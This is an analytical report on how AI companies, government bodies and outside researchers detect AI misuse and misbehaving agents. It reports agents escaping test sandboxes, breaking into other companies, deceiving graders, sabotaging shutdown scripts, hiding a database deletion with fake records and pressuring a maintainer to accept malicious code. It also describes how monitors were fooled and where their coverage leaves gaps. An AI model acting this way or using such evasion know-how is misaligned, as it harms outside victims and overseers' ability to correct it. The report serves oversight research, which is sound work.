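| Provider | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Attribution | A Chinese state-sponsored group | Operators in Russia, possibly linked to Politology | Operators in Iran, perhaps a firm working for hire |
| Stated confidence | High | Varies by claim; no agency named | Unable to identify the group |
| Published grounds | None for the link to China | Language, apparent location, internal reports, interest in Politology | Language, apparent location |
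| What outsiders could check | Very little | Public events, fact-checks and official denials | Published articles and author pages |

Outsiders could check more of OpenAI's account because influence campaigns leave public traces. The Russian operators reported that they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a divisive Ukrainian nationalist. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) found that a Peruvian news outlet had covered one such event. A Polish report about it then prompted a far-right member of the European Parliament to propose an entry ban on Bandera's supporters. OpenAI also found that the operators had claimed credit for events they did not cause, presumably to impress their superiors. Internal reports can therefore be good evidence of who runs an operation even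 if they exaggerate its effects.

In the Iranian case, OpenAI found almost 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists but did not name the outlets. NPR found some posted in the community section of the US site Daily Kos, and NBC News counted at least 21 articles by four of the invented journalists in Middle East Monitor. These finds confirm that the articles exist, but only the account data could support the claim that the authors were Iranian.

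OpenAI rated the impact of the Russian campaign 5 out of 6 and that of the Iranian one 4. Such ratings can change when outsiders look at the evidence. In October 2024, OpenAI gave a Russian campaign called Stop News a 3, largely because it appeared to have "information partnerships" with other organisations. The French agency VIGINUM and independent researchers later undercut that assessment. When OpenAI (2025) reviewed the campaign again, it found that the core X account had only 172 followers and saw no evidence that the campaign's YouTube videos had spread further.

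A provider can also see only what happens on its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that operators increasingly used several companies' models, and that one Russian campaign had used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video generators. OpenAI could see those prompts but not the videos or the accounts used to make them. It could link one group in the report to an operation that Anthropic had exposed, because Anthropic had published enough detail to compare.

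## Monitoring inside AI companies

A company that runs its own agents can watch them and read their reasoning, so it may be able to stop them before they harm anyone outside the company. OpenAI was not using its chain-of-thought monitors on the evaluations that went wrong in July 2026. Since then, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have changed how they monitor agents, and they have published enough for readers to follow an alert from the first signal to the decision to stop a run.

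### From signal to alert

Monitoring relies on four main kinds of data, and each has gaps that another can partly fill.

| Signal | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Network activity | Where an agent connects and how much data it sends | Its purpose, and harm done over permitted connections |
| Identity and permission changes | New accounts and unusual use of access rights | Harm done with rights the agent already had |
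| Tool calls | Each action the agent requests | The purpose of steps that look harmless alone |
| Chain of thought | The agent's stated purpose, often before it acts | Anything the model does not write down |

The first two come from ordinary security tools, which would react the same way to a human intruder. Both alerts that eventually led OpenAI's responders to ExploitGym, the hacking test its agents were taking, came from such tools. After the incident, OpenAI began to add *tripwires* and sensors on individual machines. Tripwires are decoys, such as fake passwords, that no legitimate job should touch. They should therefore raise few false alarms, but they detect only agents that come across them.

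Tool calls and reasoning are text, so companies usually have another language model read them. This monitor receives all or part of a transcript and a description of what to look for, then rates how serious the behaviour is. OpenAI's monitors look for deception, cheating, data theft, sabotage, destructive actions and attempts to get around safeguards. Some attacks are part of the exercise in a hacking test, so Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside evaluators to tell the monitor which targets and actions are in scope.

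Most of this monitoring is *offline*: the monitor reads a transcript after the agent has acted. Offline monitoring can limit damage but can't prevent the first harmful step. A *real-time* monitor checks an action before it happens. After the July incidents, Anthropic built a real-time classifier for its internal evaluations. If a model aggressively probes its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. A false alarm does more harm here because it ends a legitimate run, whereas one from an offline monitor only wastes a reviewer's time.

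### OpenAI's thirty-minute rules

OpenAI has extended chain-of-thought monitoring to reinforcement learning and evaluations of its frontier models, and aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. When a monitor finds something concerning, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page someone at any hour.

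OpenAI staff who receive a page may end the experiment themselves. If the safety, security and research teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a system that would automatically end an evaluation if nobody answers the page, and on a tool to stop every run of a given type at once.

These rules could have led to a much earlier pause on 19 July. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began to stop the runs at 17:37. With 30 minutes for notification and another 30 to rule out a false alarm, responders would have paused the runs by 13:03. The agents read OpenAI's 956 stored secrets at 14:43 and took full control of an Artifactory host machine at 15:59, so a pause by 13:03 could have prevented both. But the alert was about unusual use of access rights, and responders had to link it to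 ExploitGym before they knew what to pause. The tool for stopping whole classes of runs may therefore matter as much as the deadline.

It is less clear what the rules would have changed on 27 June, when responders understood the alert correctly and let the run continue. Read literally, the new rule would have required a pause because the alert was not false. But someone who considers the behaviour tolerable may still call the alert a false positive. OpenAI is trying to remove some of this discretion by listing behaviours that staff must escalate. The list includes attempts to cross a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, and the June responders had found evidence of both.

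The 30-minute goal also starts only when a monitor surfaces the activity. It does not limit how long an agent can misbehave before that.

### Testing OpenAI's hindsight estimate

OpenAI estimated that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach, but it did not explain how it reached that estimate or give a false-alarm rate.

The timing is plausible because by the first breach, at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, the agents had already done plenty that a monitor could have detected.

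| Event | Time (UTC) | Time before the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the public internet | 8 July, 00:06 | 3 days 5 hours |
| Agents start a new message board | 8 July, 16:01 | 2 days 13 hours |
| Agents run code in a Modal customer's application | 9 July, 08:30 | 1 day 20 hours |
| Agents upload files with a leaked password | 9 July, 18:59 | 1 day 10 hours |
| Agents share 14 Hugging Face credentials | 10 July, 09:41 | 19 hours |

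OpenAI says only that the monitor would have caught "the initial relevant activity" and does not name the event, so an alert about any of the first four events would make the claim true.

The monitor would not have needed to be very good, because so many agents were involved. Suppose 500 agents were misbehaving and the monitor had only a 1% chance of catching each. If those chances were independent, it would miss all of them only 0.7% of the time (0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007). The chances were probably not independent, since almost all the agents ran on the same model and may have reasoned in similar ways. Even so, it would be surprising if a working monitor had flagged none of them.

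Whether anyone would have recognised the alert as serious matters more. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test that required them to attack software. If a monitor had sent staff false alarms on 1% of 20,000 harmless runs, investigating all 200 would have taken 100 hours at 30 minutes each. Staff might have responded by pausing the whole evaluation, which would have prevented the breach, or by making the monitor less sensitive.

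OpenAI had also improved its detection methods by studying the incident, so it may have tested the monitors on a case that helped shape them.

A fairer test would freeze the monitor's design and then run it on incidents its developers had not studied, such as those at Anthropic or the UK institute. OpenAI could also run it over several months of ordinary evaluations and publish how many times a day it paged staff. Until then, the estimate is good evidence that the July agents left readable warnings, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI would have stopped the agents. Staff had already found the message board twice without ending the tests.

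### The UK institute's own incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a similar failure later the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an evaluation in which agents tried to solve a challenge on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full ability.

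In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press its maintainer to accept the change. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the actions caused real-world harm.

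The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code change. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. It also cut off internal access to the most capable models.

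AISI responded much faster than OpenAI had on 19 July, partly because its staff could tell at once which evaluation the alert came from. But detection was slow and partly lucky. AISI was relying on general network monitoring, and Tor traffic is conspicuous. An agent doing the same things over ordinary web connections, which AISI had permitted, might have gone undetected for longer. AISI says a monitor built to watch the evaluation as it ran could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner, and it is now introducing one.

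Anthropic had an incident with a similar delay in April, when contractors at data-labelling companies obtained a key to its unreleased models. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, the key gave access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. In both cases, faster detection would have saved days, far more than the hour or so that a faster response could have saved.

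### METR's findings at four companies

METR examined internal monitoring before the July incidents. For its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them. It asked whether agents could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission.

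METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected harder-to-stop rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. The July agents fit this assessment fairly well, since OpenAI could stop them once it investigated, though they had already broken into another company by then.

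METR found that the companies' monitors had caught many real instances of harmful behaviour, but that they varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled. Agents often inherit the permissions of the employee who runs them, including permission to start jobs on cloud computers, and the monitors did not cover some of those jobs.

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, where the METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks acting as a hostile model. He defeated the existing monitors with modest effort. But Anthropic would have caught him almost immediately if it had also monitored his notes and brainstorming. A model would have had to do much of that planning in its chain of thought. The models were also poor at this kind of planning. When METR gave them 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for defeating the monitoring, Anthropic's best internal models were little better than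 chance at telling them apart.

*Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reports Rein's estimate that Anthropic would catch a misbehaving model within a few days, or at most weeks. Any one action had a good chance of escaping notice, but a serious attack needs many. Suppose the company has a 20% chance of catching the model each day. The model then has a 51% chance of lasting three days (0.8³) and an 11% chance of lasting ten. Detection at that speed would be fast enough to stop a slow campaign of sabotage. But the July agents took only a little over three days to get from the open internet to Hugging Face's servers.

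The same report drew on 44 incidents that METR had documented, including agents breaking out of test environments and faking results. The incidents came from companies' public reports, private disclosures and METR's own tests. METR rated each for how far the agent had knowingly exceeded its limits and how much it had tried to avoid detection. It concluded that agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish hard tasks or appear to have finished them. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

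These 44 cases show what monitors should look for. Because they include only incidents that someone noticed and chose to report, they cannot show how often such incidents happen or what share of them the companies' monitors miss.

### What Anthropic and Google disclose

Anthropic has published unusually specific figures on how much of its internal traffic it monitors. The table is based on ai.rud.is and shows the situation in mid-July 2026, before Anthropic expanded its monitoring.

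| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Extended reasoning from common agent software | Model output | All |
| Other extended reasoning with signs of tool use | Model output | 5% |
| High-impact tool calls by common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

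Monitoring a small sample of sessions can be enough to find a common problem but not a rare one. If a monitor reads 0.2% of sessions and the same harmful behaviour occurs in 1,000 of them, it has an 86% chance of reading at least one (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰). An agent needs only one session to break into a company, and the monitor has a one in 500 chance of reading that session.

Anthropic also described an incident that its monitoring missed. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The company did not log that employee's AI use, and the agent started other agents that ran without permission checks. People discovered the incident when one of these agents deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but because of the missing logs, it has no record to confirm this.

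A monitor can also stop working without anyone noticing. For eleven months, until April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological misuse were not blocking anything in traffic from its human-feedback contractors. About 50,000 people had some 133 million exchanges with the models in that time. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the record of what they would have flagged, so the failure looked the same as no misuse. A later review of the stored transcripts found nothing concerning. OpenAI now plans to use automated programs to test regularly whether its controls still work, which should expose this kind of failure sooner.

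The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praised Anthropic for disclosing so much but doubted its argument that it would notice serious misbehaviour. Anthropic noticed that its models had broken into real systems during evaluations only after events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. It has since acknowledged that its monitoring had overlooked evaluations, especially those run with third parties. For most of them, it had reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. By the end of August, it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents.

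Google has disclosed more about what its monitoring finds than about how much it covers. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind treats its own AI agents like rogue employees* reports that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, ran a prototype offline monitor over one million coding tasks. A live version monitors Gemini Spark, one of Google's agents, and can catch problems such as accidental data deletion as they happen. By July 2026, the laboratory had also built monitoring into agents it uses internally. Its plan has four levels of monitoring and three of defence, with higher levels applying as models become better at causing harm and avoiding detection.

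Anthropic's figures are more useful to outsiders because they show where an incident could go unseen. Google's million tasks are a substantial test, but a lack of alarms is little reassurance unless people know what share of its agents' work a monitor reads.

### How many problems monitors catch

The largest published record comes from OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents, which it described in March 2026. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the monitor reviewed tens of millions of agent runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them from tests in which staff provoked the monitor. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming.

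That is at most about one alert per 10,000 runs, or some 46 a week. Anthropic's monitoring sends people around 50 cases a week, after a second automated stage has removed likely false alarms. The systems are different, so the similar numbers may be a coincidence. But a company can also adjust its thresholds to produce as many alerts as its staff can read, in which case the number depends more on staff capacity than on how the agents behave.

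OpenAI's monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and found others they had not. This is encouraging, but employees are most likely to notice conspicuous misbehaviour, so the result provides little evidence that the monitor catches subtler cases. The lack of top-level alerts also provided no evidence about evaluations outside the monitoring system, where the July intrusion began a few months later.

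Whether an alert is a false alarm depends on what the company is trying to detect. Google DeepMind found that most events its monitors flagged did not stem from adversarial intent, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026). More often, the agent had misunderstood the task or been too eager to complete it. Those alerts are false alarms if the company is trying to detect scheming, but many are real if it is trying to detect agents that exceed their permission, as the July agents did.

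OpenAI has also tested *auto-review*, a feature of its coding product in which a second model checks any tool call that needs extra permission before it runs. In preliminary experiments on runs from the Hugging Face incident, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. Like the hindsight estimate, this test used known incidents and cannot show how many harmless actions auto-review would have stopped.

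None of these results gives the share of real incidents that a company catches from start to finish. That depends on every stage of the process. Suppose that a monitor reads 25% of the relevant traffic and flags 90% of the harmful sessions it reads. A second filter passes on 80% of those, and human reviewers recognise 90% of what reaches them:

0.25 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 16%

The monitor's 90% detection rate would be a misleading summary of this system. Doubling the monitor's coverage would double the share of incidents caught, while a perfect monitor with the current coverage would raise that share only to 18%.

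Human review can fail too. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which left those environments in use for longer. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. Planted incidents could test the reviewers as well as the monitor, if the reviewers did not know the incidents were planted.

### Why monitors need legible reasoning

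Chain-of-thought monitoring works because today's models have to write out their reasoning to solve long problems. A model does a limited amount of computation for each word fragment it produces, so it writes down intermediate results and reads them back. METR found that the most capable model at each of the four companies could not carry out long chains of step-by-step reasoning without its chain of thought. A complicated attack should therefore leave a readable plan, but a simple harmful act might not, because the model can choose it without much written reasoning.

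The July agents did leave such evidence. OpenAI says they were "highly explicit" in their chains of thought about trying to deceive the automated graders.

Training can remove this advantage. Suppose a model writes that it will copy a hidden answer, and then copies it. If training penalises the written plan, the model can improve its score either by no longer cheating or by cheating without mentioning it. Both earn the same reward, and the monitor flags neither, so companies try not to train on the chain of thought.

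Anthropic found that it had accidentally exposed its models' reasoning to training in a fraction of its training runs, and traced the problem to several misconfigurations. In April 2026, it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month, rebuilt the system and added safeguards against a repeat. METR's assessment relied partly on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. Such training would make the reasoning poor evidence of what a model was doing, and the companies' statements do not rule out accidents like Anthropic's.

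The same pressure can arise indirectly when a company monitors a model during training. If every flagged attempt goes unrewarded, the model may learn to avoid being flagged rather than stop the behaviour. Anthropic modified its training classifier to avoid this incentive. OpenAI is expanding chain-of-thought monitoring in training while also adding reward models that discourage misaligned behaviour. To keep the monitors informative, it will need to keep them separate from the reward models.

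A model's reasoning can also be readable but wrong. In one case, Anthropic's new monitor treated a real attack as simulated because the model's reasoning described it that way. A monitor that checks the reasoning against network records and tool results would be harder to mislead.

Future models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) says the company is preparing for the loss of readable reasoning, despite having invested heavily in monitoring it. The company expects to rely next on *AI control*, a set of safeguards meant to work even if the model is trying to defeat them. Infrastructure alerts would still work too, since neither AISI's Tor alert nor OpenAI's alert of 19 July depended on reading an agent's reasoning. But both alerts came days after agents had begun to act against outsiders, while a readable plan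 can give a warning before they start.

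## Early-warning signals outside the companies

Governments, possible victims and most researchers cannot read the transcripts and alerts inside an AI company. To judge whether a danger is growing, they have to rely on outside evidence such as test results, news stories, users' complaints, companies' disclosures and records of attacks. Intelligence agencies have long used a method called *indications and warning* to handle scattered evidence like this.

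### How indications and warning works

US agencies developed the method after the Second World War to anticipate threats such as missile launches and troop deployments. It has six steps.

1. Name the danger precisely enough that people can agree on whether it has arrived.
2. Choose indicators, which are observable signs that should appear before the danger does. An army preparing to invade might move field hospitals towards the border.
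3. Set a baseline for each indicator. Armies also move field hospitals for exercises, so analysts need to know how often that happens in a normal year.
4. Collect evidence on the chosen indicators.
5. Judge whether the evidence departs from the baseline, and whether an innocent explanation fits it as well.
6. Warn someone who can act, in terms that tell them how urgent the matter is.

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapt this method for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. They define loss of control as a state in which an AI system has departed so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the results. They call a sign on their list an *indicator* and a documented case of it an *indication*. The list has seven indicators:

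- **Scheming:** covertly pursuing unintended goals while appearing to follow the intended ones.
- **Manipulation:** exploiting vulnerable users, human operators or other AI systems.
- **Deception:** creating false beliefs through misstatement or omission.
- **Self-preservation:** avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement.
- **Unauthorised resource acquisition:** obtaining access, permissions, data or human help beyond the set limits.
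- **Goal misgeneralisation:** competently pursuing a goal that gave good results in training but is wrong in a new situation.
- **Model and behaviour drift:** gradually losing safe behaviour over time.

The warning scale has five levels above a baseline of zero.

| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications anywhere |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
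| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in production, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3, high | Several production incidents with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators in one system; or indicators becoming more frequent or sophisticated |
| 4, severe | Widespread production incidents; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
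| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, harm at scale |

The third step is the weak point because the scale uses words such as "isolated", "multiple" and "widespread" without giving numbers for them. Two analysts with the same evidence could therefore choose different levels.

The indicators also overlap. In 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, then created more than 4,000 fake user records, which hid the deletion. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues link this behaviour to deception, self-preservation and scheming, so this one incident counts as three indicators. It also involved concealment and measurable harm, so it meets most of the Level 4 criteria. Yet few people would call it a severe loss of control, because the damage stayed within one company and people soon discovered it.

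### Rating the July intrusion

On 6 August, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) applied the scale to the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic's evaluation incidents and AISI's own incident. It identified two indicators in the Hugging Face case. The agents had acquired resources without authority, and they had pursued a narrow test objective far beyond its intended limits, which the paper classed as goal misgeneralisation. It rated all three cases at Level 2 because the behaviour had reached real systems and each case involved acquiring resources without authority.

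Level 3 fits the published criteria better. Two indicators in one system are enough for that level, and three sets of incidents involving two developers' models look like a consistent pattern. The think tank also notes that earlier OpenAI models had met the same sandbox obstacle and given up, so the behaviour was becoming more sophisticated. In the AISI case, the think tank counted three indicators, which meets one of the Level 4 criteria. However, AISI found no resulting harm, and it is unclear from the scale whether a case must meet every Level 4 criterion. The best argument for a lower rating is that the agents were taking tests rather than doing ordinary work for customers, but the think tank treated the behaviour as having appeared in deployment.

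The Replit case, as an isolated production incident, had already justified Level 2 a year earlier. If so, the rating did not change when agents broke into another company, and a reader who followed only the level would have received no new warning.

The rating also came 26 days after the first breach. Outsiders could hardly have produced it sooner, since the first public sign was Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July, five days after the breach. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues had suggested looking for unexpected network connections and unusual permission requests. These indicators were well chosen, since the July agents produced plenty of both, but outsiders couldn't collect them because the records were inside OpenAI.

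In all the incidents, someone had switched off some safety filters, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had a route to the internet. These three conditions may be better early indicators than any on the main list because they exist before an agent misbehaves. A regulator or outside evaluator could ask about them before a test begins.

### Lead times and blind spots

The available signals differ greatly in how early they arrive.

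| Signal | When it usually arrives | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Months before an incident | Whether, when and where a model will use the ability |
| Vulnerability records | Before an attack, if the flaw is already known | Who will exploit the flaw, and flaws nobody has reported |
| Users' public posts | Minutes to days after a small incident | Anything users cannot see or may not share |
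| Incident databases | Days to months after an incident | Incidents that the press ignores |
| Providers' threat reports | Weeks to months after an incident | Other companies' services, private models and whatever the provider omits |

**Capability tests** gave the earliest warning of the July intrusion. METR's report on the risk of rogue deployments came out in May, about two months before the breach, but it did not identify a particular company, test or target.

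Test results also depend heavily on the set-up. In trials by Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. In later trials, clearer instructions that shutdown took priority reduced sabotage but did not stop it in all models. Good results may also be falsely reassuring. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models' awareness of being evaluated reduced their covert behaviour. Tests can also create the danger they are meant to reveal. The incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all began in cybersecurity evaluations.

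**Incident databases** collect cases after the fact, mostly from the news. The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of harms involving AI. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that it added 148 entries from May to July, or about 11 a week. By 21 September, its front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, showed entry 1697, which implies that the pace had barely changed. That entry concerned a former police officer in California who reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman and her partners. Such cases belong in the database, but they make its total a poor measure of whether people are losing control of agents. The steady pace may also partly reflect how quickly editors can process cases.

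The OECD's monitor gathers news articles and uses AI to classify them, and it sometimes logs coverage of incident counts as incidents. In late August, newspapers covered a sharp rise in cases at the Loss of Control Observatory, a British project that counts AI misbehaviour reported on the social network X. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) records this coverage as an incident, and its automated explanation lists "injury to persons via cyberattacks" among the harms. The monitor had treated coverage of the Observatory's March study the same way, in OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026). Hundreds of cases thus became one entry, and an analyst who saw the rise in both the monitor and the Observatory's data could easily count one source as two.

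**Providers' threat reports** contain evidence that nobody else has, but the provider decides when to publish it. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, included Anthropic's first three incidents in its brief of 3 August, four days after the company disclosed them. The earliest of the three dated from April, so CERT-EU's warning came more than three months late because it depended on the company's disclosure.

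*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) observed on 30 November that companies still decide how, when and what to report after such incidents. The companies may be withholding a great deal. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) quotes a September Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected model behaviour. An episode may be trivial, so this figure is not comparable with a count of incidents, but it shows how little of the raw material outsiders have.

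**Vulnerability and attack data** matter most when no provider is involved. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes a June demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers used openly available models, running locally, to power a worm, a program that spreads from one device to the next, which adapted its strategy as it spread. If someone released such a worm, no AI company's logs would record it, and the first evidence would come from the networks it attacked.

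A vulnerability record can help a defender without identifying any attacker. The JadePuffer operator got in through a known flaw in Langflow, so fixing it would have closed that route. But such records could not have prevented the July intrusion. OpenAI reported one Artifactory flaw to JFrog five days before the breach, but its agents soon found another way out.

Attack data rarely show whether an AI was involved, but the 2024 decoy-server study could serve as a baseline. Repeating it with the same servers and tests could show whether agents have become a larger share of attackers.

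### How the Loss of Control Observatory finds its cases

The Observatory tries to avoid the delays of databases by going directly to users. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs it, and AISI funded the prototype. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) explains the method and gives results from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026.

The researchers searched X for posts that mentioned AI, included words suggesting either misbehaviour or shock, and had an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model discarded clearly irrelevant posts. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the rest, including the screenshots, and scored each from 0 to 9 for how credible and serious the evidence was. Posts that scored at least 5 counted, unless they described experiments. Finally, they merged posts about the same event.

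| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed the first model | 183,420 |
| Posts that scored 5 or more | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

In one incident, an OpenClaw agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user told it to stop. In another, a Claude agent wrote itself a message approving a deployment and then attributed it to the user. A third agent failed to start Claude Opus as requested, then pretended to be Opus for seven hours. Only the attack on the Matplotlib maintainer scored 8, and no incident scored 9. About 74% scored 5, which can mean that the evidence was partial, the behaviour minor or the source somewhat doubtful.

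Few of these cases meet the think tank's definition of loss of control, because users could usually stop the agent and undo the damage. Shaffer Shane and colleagues call them "scheming-related", a category that includes disobedience without concealment. They accept that in many cases the agent could simply have misunderstood its instructions.

To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the experts scored 0.70 with each other, and Claude scored 0.77 with their combined ratings. This is good evidence that Claude can rank posts about as well as a person can, but much weaker evidence about the total, because the researchers chose the 52 posts to cover the behaviours of interest, and even rare errors on ordinary posts could matter. If Claude wrongly passed one in 500 of the 183,420 posts it read, it would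 add about 367 false reports, or 41% of the 895. A test of 52 posts could easily miss an error rate that low.

Fake screenshots are another risk. Links to shared chats are hard to forge, but most agent actions happen outside chat windows, where a screenshot may be the only evidence. The Observatory asks the model to judge whether a post is plausible, and people review mainly the highest-scoring cases. A simple improvement would be to draw 100 counted incidents at random each month, contact the people who posted them, and publish the share that can be confirmed.

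### More agents, more attention or worse behaviour

The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month of the study to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. For this to happen, people must have used agents more, agents must have misbehaved more often, or users must have posted a larger share of what they saw.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to separate the effect of attention by counting all the posts that passed the first model, credible or not. These rose by a factor of 1.7, and general complaints about AI rose by a factor of 1.3. Dividing the 4.9-fold rise by 1.7 leaves a factor of about 2.9 for everything else. But several companies released more capable agents during those months, and OpenClaw appeared in November. If people used agents about three times as much by the end, that could explain the remaining rise without any change in how agents behaved.

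Outsiders can't check this, because only the companies know how many sessions there were. Matias and Zhang report that by early 2026 developers had deployed hundreds of thousands of tools for agents, and that half of those downloaded were for use in unconstrained environments. These figures make rapid growth in use plausible, but they don't measure it.

Dividing by 1.7 is an uncertain correction. Users complain more when agents misbehave more, so the correction may remove part of a real increase. It may also be too small, because users who have read about scheming are more likely to take the screenshot that makes a complaint credible.

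IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) reports that the Observatory counted 306 incidents in July, up from 158 in June. Newspapers correctly reported that cases had nearly doubled, but the Observatory had already counted 319 in the 32 days to 12 March. Unless its method changed in between, July was a return to an earlier level. DoNews' *英国AI失控事件激增* (2026), an automatically generated summary of the same findings, gives a record high of 11.3 incidents a day for the 30 days to 7 August, only 13% above the 10 a day of February and March.

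June may have been an unusually quiet month. The running total reached 1,664 by 9 August, and Eastern Eye reports that more than 1,600 of these cases date from 2026. Subtracting the cases from June and July, and about 100 for early August, leaves about 1,100 for January to May, or roughly 220 a month.

Hugging Face's disclosure on July 16 also drew intense publicity. The Observatory could use its daily counts to check whether the rise began before the disclosure, in which case the publicity could not explain it.

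There is some evidence of a real deterioration. InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026) reports that the share of cases with more serious consequences also rose. More attention to these incidents would not necessarily raise that share. However, it might encourage people to post dramatic cases, and agents with access to more files and accounts can do more damage without behaving any worse. Overall, the counts are reasonable evidence that people are encountering more of these incidents than in late 2025, but weak evidence that the average agent has become less obedient.

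The total is still probably too low. Most of the cases came from software developers, and many other users work under confidentiality rules or do not use X. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues give the example of an aid-distribution system that maximises speed by neglecting people who are hard to reach, and those people would have no transcript to post. Researchers could measure the rate of incidents as well as the total by recruiting a fixed group of users to log every session and every incident, whether or not it seems interesting.

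### A running-sum alarm

An analyst who watches a monthly count needs a rule for when to raise the alarm. Reacting to every high month would cause many false alarms, while waiting for one enormous month could miss a steady climb. A *running sum* adds up the excess from month to month:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − baseline − allowance)

Here x(t) is this month's count, the baseline is the normal count, and the allowance is an extra margin that the analyst is willing to ignore. The sum S never falls below zero, so a few quiet months cannot offset a later rise. Suppose the baseline is 160, the allowance is 20, and the alarm sounds when S exceeds 100. Each month then adds its count minus 180 to S.

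With invented monthly counts of 165, 190, 230 and 310, the sum is 0, 10, 60 and then 190, and the alarm sounds in the fourth month. An alarm level of 50 would have given a month's more warning but would cause more false alarms.

Suppose users became more willing to post, and by the fourth month reported a 70% larger share of the incidents they saw than in the first. The table corrects for this by dividing each count by the change in reporting.

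| Month | Count | Running sum | Reporting compared with month 1 | Corrected count | Corrected running sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 165 | 0 | Same | 165 | 0 |
| 2 | 190 | 10 | 10% higher | 173 | 0 |
| 3 | 230 | 60 | 30% higher | 177 | 0 |
| 4 | 310 | 190 | 70% higher | 182 | 2 |

Nearly all of the rise came from reporting, so it no longer justifies an alarm. Missing a real increase is more dangerous than raising a false alarm. If incidents double while the share that users post halves, perhaps because employers have banned sharing transcripts, the count stays at 160 and triggers no alarm.

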